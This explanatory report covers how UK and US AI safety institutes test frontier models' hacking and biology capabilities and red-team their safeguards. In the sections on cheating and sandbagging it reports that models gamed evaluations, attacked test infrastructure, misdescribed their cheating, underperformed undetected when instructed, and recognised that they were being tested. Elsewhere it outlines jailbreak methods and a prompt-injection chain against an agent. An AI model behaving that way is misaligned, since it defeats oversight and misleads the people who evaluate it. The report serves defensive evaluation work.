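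AISI's later publications support the Telegraph's report. On 2 December, AISI published new results from its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They included tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Anthropic had therefore resumed sharing its most restricted line of models with AISI, in a form that no customer could buy.

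OpenAI has also continued to give AISI deep access. A day earlier, AISI had published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives the results of hacking tests on both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach in every attempt. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models.

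## How dangerous-capability tests show where safeguards are needed

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled to find out what the safeguards were holding back. Developers can use the results to decide where safeguards are worth their drawbacks. If a model can't help anyone break into a network, making it refuse questions about network security only frustrates the engineers who defend networks. Refusals may be justified despite that frustration if the model can take over a network by itself.

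### From a threat to a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts by identifying a possible harm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, examines an attack in which an intruder with access to a small company's network takes control of all of it. The testers used a simulated network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, and divided the attack into 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, so they could measure progress long before any model completed the attack. A model that stops at step 20 is closer to being dangerous than one that stops at step 5, although both have failed.

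A score means little without a human baseline. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, so a model that finishes it does work for which a criminal would otherwise need a specialist for several days.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. The testers told the model to attack, connected it to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They ran the test ten times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and get stuck on the next. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

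Before a developer can act on such a score, someone has to determine what it means outside the test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The developer then compares this conclusion with its own rules about which capabilities require which safeguards.

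### Five kinds of test

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two private question sets, one on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than these experts in relative terms. A model that beat the biology experts by that margin would answer about 61% of the questions correctly.

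A model can know many facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. For long written tasks, AISI asks for a complete set of laboratory instructions, called a protocol, and other AI models score it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential and could not work. AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

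In an agent task, the model takes actions such as searching databases, running programs or looking for a flaw in software, and testers check whether it reached the goal. Many of AISI's hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Each challenge tests one or two skills, but a real attack requires dozens of actions in the right order. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones, where an early mistake can make a later step impossible.

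Unlike these tests, an uplift study includes people in the role of someone who wants to do harm. Uplift studies are slow and expensive because researchers need enough participants to distinguish the model's effect from chance. But they come closest to measuring what a developer needs to know about a chatbot, which is how much more a customer can do with it than without it.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

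In one uplift study, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are successes divided by failures. If 10 of every 100 people in the internet group succeed, their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 0.52, which corresponds to 34 successes in every 100 people. The success rate in this example is then 3.4 times as high, not 4.7 times. The table repeats the calculation for other hypothetical starting rates.

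| Success with the internet alone (imagined) | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Success at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

The ratio is the same in every row, but a company might reasonably respond to the rows differently. In the first row, more than nine in ten novices still fail with the model's help. In the last, half could succeed without it. A developer therefore needs to know the success rates with and without the model, as well as the ratio.

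The interval is wide, but all of it lies well above 1, the value that would mean the model made no difference, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The study does not show whether novices who write a feasible protocol could also obtain the materials and carry out the work. AISI has some evidence on this from internal studies, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more often were more likely to succeed. The extra consultation may not have caused the higher success rate, because a careful, determined person may both ask more questions and make fewer mistakes.

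The study gives developers a reason to apply safeguards to this kind of help even if an expert would find the model's answers unremarkable, because the danger comes from the number of people who could not previously have written the document.

### The trend up to 2025

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert tasks, which normally require at least ten years' experience. Models also went from almost never finishing software tasks that take a person an hour to finishing more than 40% of them.

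AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long it would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change matters to anyone planning safeguards because task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with nearly threefold at the slower one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend.

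### The cyber tests of 2026

For about three weeks, Mythos Preview was the only model to have finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 finished it at the end of April, in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On the hardest set of separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 also worked out how one program functioned in under 11 minutes, which might take an expert 12 hours.

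Neither comparison shows which model was better at hacking. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so three successes and two are practically the same result. A low success rate is not very reassuring either, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries if nothing stops the attacker from trying again. The simulation's lack of defenders matters so much partly because real defenders might notice the first failure.

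Anthropic's Mythos Preview also improved without a change of name. The AI Security Institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. A developer that checks capabilities only when it launches a new product could miss a jump like this.

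In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to see how far it was behind the leading closed models, because Moonshot planned to release its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

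The gap was large, but the institutes had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on for the public. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks. So although the strongest American models were better at hacking, Kimi K3 might have been more likely to help an ordinary criminal. CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability was less certain than those for other models because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

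By then The Last Ones was too easy a test to tell the best models apart. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers left open on purpose. The models' goal was to gain control of the research department's Windows systems, and they had to work out for themselves how to do it.

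AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and a fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). A typical run took longer than the five hours in the headlines. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The price is still alarming, since many small criminal groups could afford it.

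The range was easier than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so skip the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated software guarded the machines, but no security team was watching. These weaknesses make it hard to say how the models would do against a well-run bank. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the improvement between the models is real.

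### How a result leads to a safeguard

Developers decide in advance what a dangerous result will oblige them to do. They write thresholds into their safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's capabilities to the protection it needs. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. It sets two tests for a "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High", and a model that meets either one has crossed the threshold:

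- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, without human help.
- The model can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of capability measurement leading to new safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical-level cyber capabilities in the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

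Further tests led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were already public, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers. The company therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of a computer.

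In response to that classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and made it stricter with accounts that looked risky. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI released Astra two days later with new model-level, system-level and access safeguards, all tied to a measured capability.

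### Influence or coincidence?

OpenAI's own tests led to this decision. In August the company credited its internal evaluations and unnamed experts, and promised that government agencies would test the model afterwards. AISI tested Astra before the public could use it, and may have told OpenAI things that strengthened the company's resolve. But neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied the release, names an institute or gives an institute's result as the reason for a safeguard.

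Zero Energy cannot have been the reason either, because AISI published it three months after the release. It is still useful as an independent check, because a company that classifies its own models could be too lenient or too alarmed, and a government test on a different network helps to detect either error. Two OpenAI models, given only a goal, had carried out a complete attack on a protected network, which is close to the second test for a Critical capability.

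Outside testers do not always agree with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as "hardened". OpenAI's experts attacked a well-protected browser and operating system, AISI attacked a network with some protections missing, and Irregular used its own targets. If a threshold depends on that word, a developer has plenty of room to decide whether its model has crossed it.

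AISI's published report on Mythos Preview did not cause Anthropic to restrict the model's release, because the report came out afterwards. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, kept it from general sale because of the risk to cybersecurity, and described its abilities in a 244-page model card. AISI's later report confirmed that Anthropic had reason to be worried. The order of publication does not rule out earlier influence, since an institute may give a company its results in private long before publishing them.

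A comparison with GPT-5.5 also suggests that test scores alone don't determine safeguards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but had a very different launch. If an institute's score decided how a company released a model, the two launches should have been similar, so the companies' own policies and judgement evidently mattered more.

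An institute's influence is documented only when a developer names the institute's finding and describes what it changed as a result. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it explained that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards. The public explanations for Astra give no comparable account of capability results. One likely reason is that a large developer can run capability tests earlier and more often than any institute, so it usually knows that its model is dangerous before the government does. The developer has less of an advantage in finding weaknesses that its own staff overlooked.

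Capability results may matter more to people outside the company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. That left very little time to build better safeguards, but it gave defenders an early estimate of the capabilities criminals would soon be able to download.

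### Too little effort in the test

Test scores depend on how many tokens the testers let a model use. Mythos Preview was still making progress in The Last Ones as it neared the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with more. On Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had capped the hardest tasks in a separate set of hacking tests at 50 million. The same cap on Zero Energy would have stopped at least half of the runs before the model finished, and AISI might then have reported that the network usually withstood the attack.

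AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model could then reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. After a model's release, criminals can spend much longer than two weeks making the same improvements.

AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train a closed model further and does not always build special tools for each one. Developers can allow for this by adding safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. In August, for example, OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it tightened security because it could not rule this out.

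### Cheating

A model can also score higher than its abilities justify. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task or against its rules. In a hacking test, for example, the model is supposed to find a hidden flag by breaking into the target, but it might instead search the internet for the solution or attack the software that runs the test. A tester who counted only the flags would then overestimate the model's hacking skill.

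All five models that AISI examined tried to cheat, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Over 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempts, at 14.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Mythos Preview (7.8%). Most of these attempts may have achieved nothing, and the automated monitor AISI used to find them probably missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

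AISI once set up a test wrongly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models about their cheating did not help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said it had been allowed. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the results it has reported. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a similar effort at CAISI, which built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests.

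Testers may not have time for this checking. When a company gives them only a few days before a launch, they may have to choose between running more tests and making sure that the ones they ran are sound. A mistake can invalidate an entire evaluation. Cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

### Models that hold back

The opposite error is more dangerous. If a model deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging), the developer may release it without a safeguard it needs. When told to sandbag, models can fail at dangerous tasks while doing harmless ones as well as before, and they sometimes fool automated monitors.

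By 2025 there was little sign that models deliberately did badly on tests without being told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that reasoned about doing badly on purpose, but the search could find such plans only if models wrote them down. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being caught when testers told it to evade the monitors, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These results don't show how often Astra would underperform without being told to, but a search like AISI's would now be less likely to find the problem if it existed.

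Testers can look inside the model instead. AISI has tried probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models, even when the tasks were hard, but less well on a larger model doing a complicated job with tools. If the model is closed, outside testers also need the developer to give them access to that activity or run the probes for them.

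To underperform deliberately in a test, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. In a few of the transcripts, models did so and then acted differently. Hiding the test is hard. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

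Capability tests are meant to measure a model's best effort, so a score can still be accurate when the model recognises that it is being tested. The score becomes misleading if the model has a reason to appear weaker than it is. Testers can check for this by comparing results across many versions of a task, including harmless ones that require the same skills. If a model can repair a complicated program but makes beginner's mistakes when the same work would help an attacker, testers should not report that it lacks the ability.

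## How institutes find weaknesses in safeguards and get them fixed

Developers learn from capability tests what help their safeguards must stop a model from giving. Red teamers then try to get that help from the model anyway. When they succeed, the institute reports the weakness, the developer's engineers judge how serious it is and fix it, and the red teamers attack again.

### From the first attack to the retest

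Before testing starts, the institute and the developer need to agree on what counts as a failure. When AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI gave it a set of malicious requests that the safeguards were meant to block. Testers probe the safeguards by hand and with automated tools, looking for a method that bypasses them for every request in the set.

Testers also have to check whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by running the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on CyberGym, a set of tasks about software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes.

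The testers' report has to let the developer's engineers repeat the attack. OpenAI asks its private testers for a full record of each one.

The developer then decides which weaknesses to fix first (triage). OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and the monitors could catch any of them. For GPT-5.6, its monitors caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples. If each miss were independent of the others, an attacker would get five such exchanges in a row past the monitors about once in 3,600 attempts. A universal jailbreak makes the attacker much less dependent on luck, because a method that gets past the monitors once will probably work again.

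In the summer of 2026 developers still had no common way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

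A company that grades the severity of its own failures has an interest in grading them low. Under the draft, Anthropic may raise a grade above the calculated score but may not lower it, which helps only if the calculated scores are fair. Anthropic later reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but critical is the top level, so this result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

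People already disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving what he presented as useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. An outsider can't settle that argument from the screenshots alone, but an institute with access to the company's content rules and a helpful-only model can compare the answers against both.

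After the repair, testers have to repeat the old attack, try variations of it, and search for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all three kinds of retest. OpenAI first ran earlier jailbreaks against the new model, and the known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations of them also failed. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found several, missed by the first two retests, that got the model to help develop exploits, so it had to make further repairs.

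A retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by blocking too much. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

### Anthropic rebuilds a safeguard

Over the year to September 2025, AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic deployed them. A false note saying a person had already reviewed an exchange could get it past some early versions, a flaw Anthropic then patched. Other attacks disguised forbidden content with ciphers or altered characters, or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. In response, Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text and adjusted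 its filters.

One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured the safeguard rather than teaching the classifiers to recognise that particular jailbreak, because it concluded that the weakness lay in the design.

The hobbyist with the home-made code shows why a redesign might be worth the trouble. A developer could train its classifier on examples of his code, which would block his old messages. But he might get through again by altering the code slightly, and the developer would need more examples. A safeguard that could identify what he and the model were discussing, however they wrote it, would protect against his next code as well. But such a redesign takes longer and may cause new errors.

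Anthropic did not describe its new design or report how well the design withstood similar attacks later. It said its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", but no finite number of tests could establish that claim. Universal jailbreaks remained possible. By September 2025 the government testers had built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

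The institutes' influence extended beyond the classifiers. They questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed for its assumptions about attackers, how it monitored models after release, and how quickly it could respond to a new threat. Anthropic says their questions helped it see where it needed more evidence, but gives no example of a decision it changed as a result.

### A summer of attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

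AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its team included jailbreakers and biosecurity specialists and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of fixes.

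Some repairs were changes to the product. AISI tested the complete product and found configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have fixed these faults, because a classifier can only catch content that passes through it. OpenAI singled out this testing as especially useful.

Other reports led OpenAI to fix how it enforced its policies, though it described these fixes only in general terms. Enforcement can fail even when detection works. For example, a monitor might flag a user's request for help with a pathogen, but a software bug could keep the flag from counting against the user's account.

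The third kind of repair was to train the classifiers further. AISI had found a set of universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. A good vulnerability report can therefore remain useful long after the flaw is fixed, because engineers can run the same attack on every later version.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one, so an ordinary criminal with one account is less dangerous than the testers' success suggests. Bans would do less to stop a well-funded group that can replace its accounts.

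AISI was not solely responsible for the improvement, since OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours. The repairs were largely confined to biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took far longer to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other harmful subjects, because companies had invested in protecting a few areas.

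### Two "useless" flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-known finding is an attack on ChatGPT Agent. In July 2025 its team found two previously unknown software flaws in the product, but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then got around those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection that took over the agent.

The complete attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. For example, if a user asked the agent to compare hotel prices while logged in to email, the attacker could have used that email account. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time.

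CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Engineers can often repair an ordinary software flaw quickly because they can find the faulty code and change it. A jailbreak usually exploits something a model or classifier has learned, which is harder to locate, and fixing it may require new training.

The quick repair closed this route, but agents could still be hijacked. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT Agent resisted 58% of test attacks attempting one kind of data theft before OpenAI's wider red-teaming programme and 67% afterwards, so about a third still worked. Later models did much better on different tests. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were OpenAI's own tests, and an attacker can try more than once.

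CAISI's team had specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and the attack required both. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

Almost all public information about these three cases comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete improvements, but refers readers to the companies for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore choose which flaws to describe, and neither published a list of reports it had rejected or not yet acted on.

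Press coverage does not make up for this. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless, but OpenAI's post attributes that view to CAISI. The post is probably right, since the article relies on it, but CAISI has not published a detailed account that would settle the matter.

### Unfinished repairs in 2026

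OpenAI's 2026 system cards disclose more about repairs left unfinished or unchecked. AISI took six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI made several updates in response, but AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem.

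OpenAI also had outside red teams test GPT-5.5, and the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak from those tests that OpenAI had verified. These results are encouraging, but they cover the outside teams' jailbreaks, not AISI's. A customer reading the card at launch could learn that OpenAI had responded to AISI's finding, but not whether AISI could still break the safeguards.

Two months later, the US government responded to a much less serious weakness by imposing export controls. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed the controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users.

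Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor but still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

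In this case the institute checked a fix for a weakness that someone else had found. Its verdict could have helped the government decide whether to let the model back on the market, although Anthropic doesn't say how much it influenced the decision. The fix, a new classifier, flagged more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. A company whose product is off the market has a strong reason to choose a fix that blocks too much over one that might let the original technique through again.

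Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it develops in response for independent testing. If it does so, American testers will be able to check important fixes without negotiating access each time.

Testing of GPT-5.6 provides the clearest evidence that fixing individual jailbreaks can leave the underlying weakness in place. AISI tested the model's safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI had improved the system. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its capabilities. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

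OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. The best attack from that search no longer worked after the repairs. AISI's results show that blocking that attack guarantees little about attacks the search did not find. By the end of 2025, AISI had already found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in another test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. This is consistent with AISI's findings, because AISI's testers had inside information that a real attacker would lack. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 was much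 harder to jailbreak than some rivals but still had weaknesses that an expert with such information could find.

OpenAI then strengthened the monitors around its next model and tried to make the model itself more resistant to jailbreaks. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests without help from other safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not memorised those. This makes the result better evidence of a general fix than a test with familiar jailbreaks would be, although OpenAI wrote the test.

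Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's account of these jailbreak tests doesn't mention a government institute, so it doesn't show whether AISI's testers, who had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, also attacked Astra's.

Developers of open-weight models have to finish finding and fixing weaknesses before release. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers filter the training data to limit misuse. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive further training.

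### One test or many?

CAISI made its most important finding only because it kept going when the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked useless. The testers who refined a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers also needed time to return to an earlier result. Anthropic says single evaluations are valuable, but testers who keep working with a system learn to find more complex weaknesses. OpenAI has reached the same conclusion, and it hires the same private red teams for successive launches so that they don't have to start from scratch.

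Repeated work also makes a proper retest possible. Testers with regular access can attack a repair the week after the engineers finish it, and if they receive a faulty test version like the one for GPT-5.5, they lose a few days rather than their only chance to retest.

A single test just before launch still has an advantage over months of testing prototypes, because it can examine the version that customers will get. A developer may fix every flaw in a prototype and then connect the classifier wrongly in the finished product. AISI found configuration faults at OpenAI, so this worry is realistic. The best arrangement is probably continuous testing followed by a final attack on the release version.

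Long collaborations have drawbacks too. Testers who know a company's defences well may keep trying the same kinds of attack, and engineers may become good at stopping those particular testers. New attackers can help reveal this. Long collaborations also take up staff time that an institute could spend on other companies. FAR.AI's results suggest that an institute might achieve more by spending a few weeks on a model whose safeguards can be broken for less than $300 than by doing a sixth round of testing on one of the best-protected systems.

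### Institutes, bounty hunters and private red teams

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for useful reports. Security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. Anthropic finds that public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to detect.

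Bounty hunters can also show a company how well its safeguards resist ordinary attackers, which an institute can't easily do. They usually attack the product that everyone uses, without seeing the monitors' reasoning, so their position is close to that of a real criminal. If thousands of them fail, that is good evidence that ordinary attackers will struggle. It is weaker evidence about spies, who may have more money and patience than a bounty hunter and no reason to report what they find.

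Private red teams are harder to distinguish from an institute. The four that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month, and OpenAI let them see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, much as it did for AISI. They also found weaknesses, all of which OpenAI addressed before launch. OpenAI's account shows that AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in a system that OpenAI and several skilled teams had also attacked. But OpenAI doesn't say how many weaknesses the private teams found or how serious they were, so this doesn't show that AISI's testers were better.

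Another advantage of an institute is that the state pays its staff, so they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They can also work with intelligence analysts and weapons specialists, and can warn ministers if a company releases a model with a serious weakness. They may test the safeguards of several competing companies, which helps them recognise a kind of flaw they have already seen elsewhere. Confidentiality limits what they can pass on, but they can still use what they have learned to choose their next attack.

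A developer can leave much of the search for common flaws to bounty hunters and private teams. It makes better use of an institute's specialists by giving them an early prototype it can still redesign, or by asking them to judge whether a jailbroken answer would help someone build a weapon.

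## How the strength of a safeguard is measured

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. That record doesn't help a developer decide whether a new classifier is worth deploying, because a safeguard that is broken in minutes and one that holds for days both count as broken. The amount of work the attack took is a more useful measure. Most criminals have limited time and skill, so a safeguard that takes more of both to break will stop more of them, even if AISI's experts always break it eventually.

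### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurement of this kind is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI timed how long experts took to find a universal jailbreak that would make each of two leading systems, released six months apart, answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the earlier system took 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. That is at least 42 times as much effort, which AISI rounds to 40.

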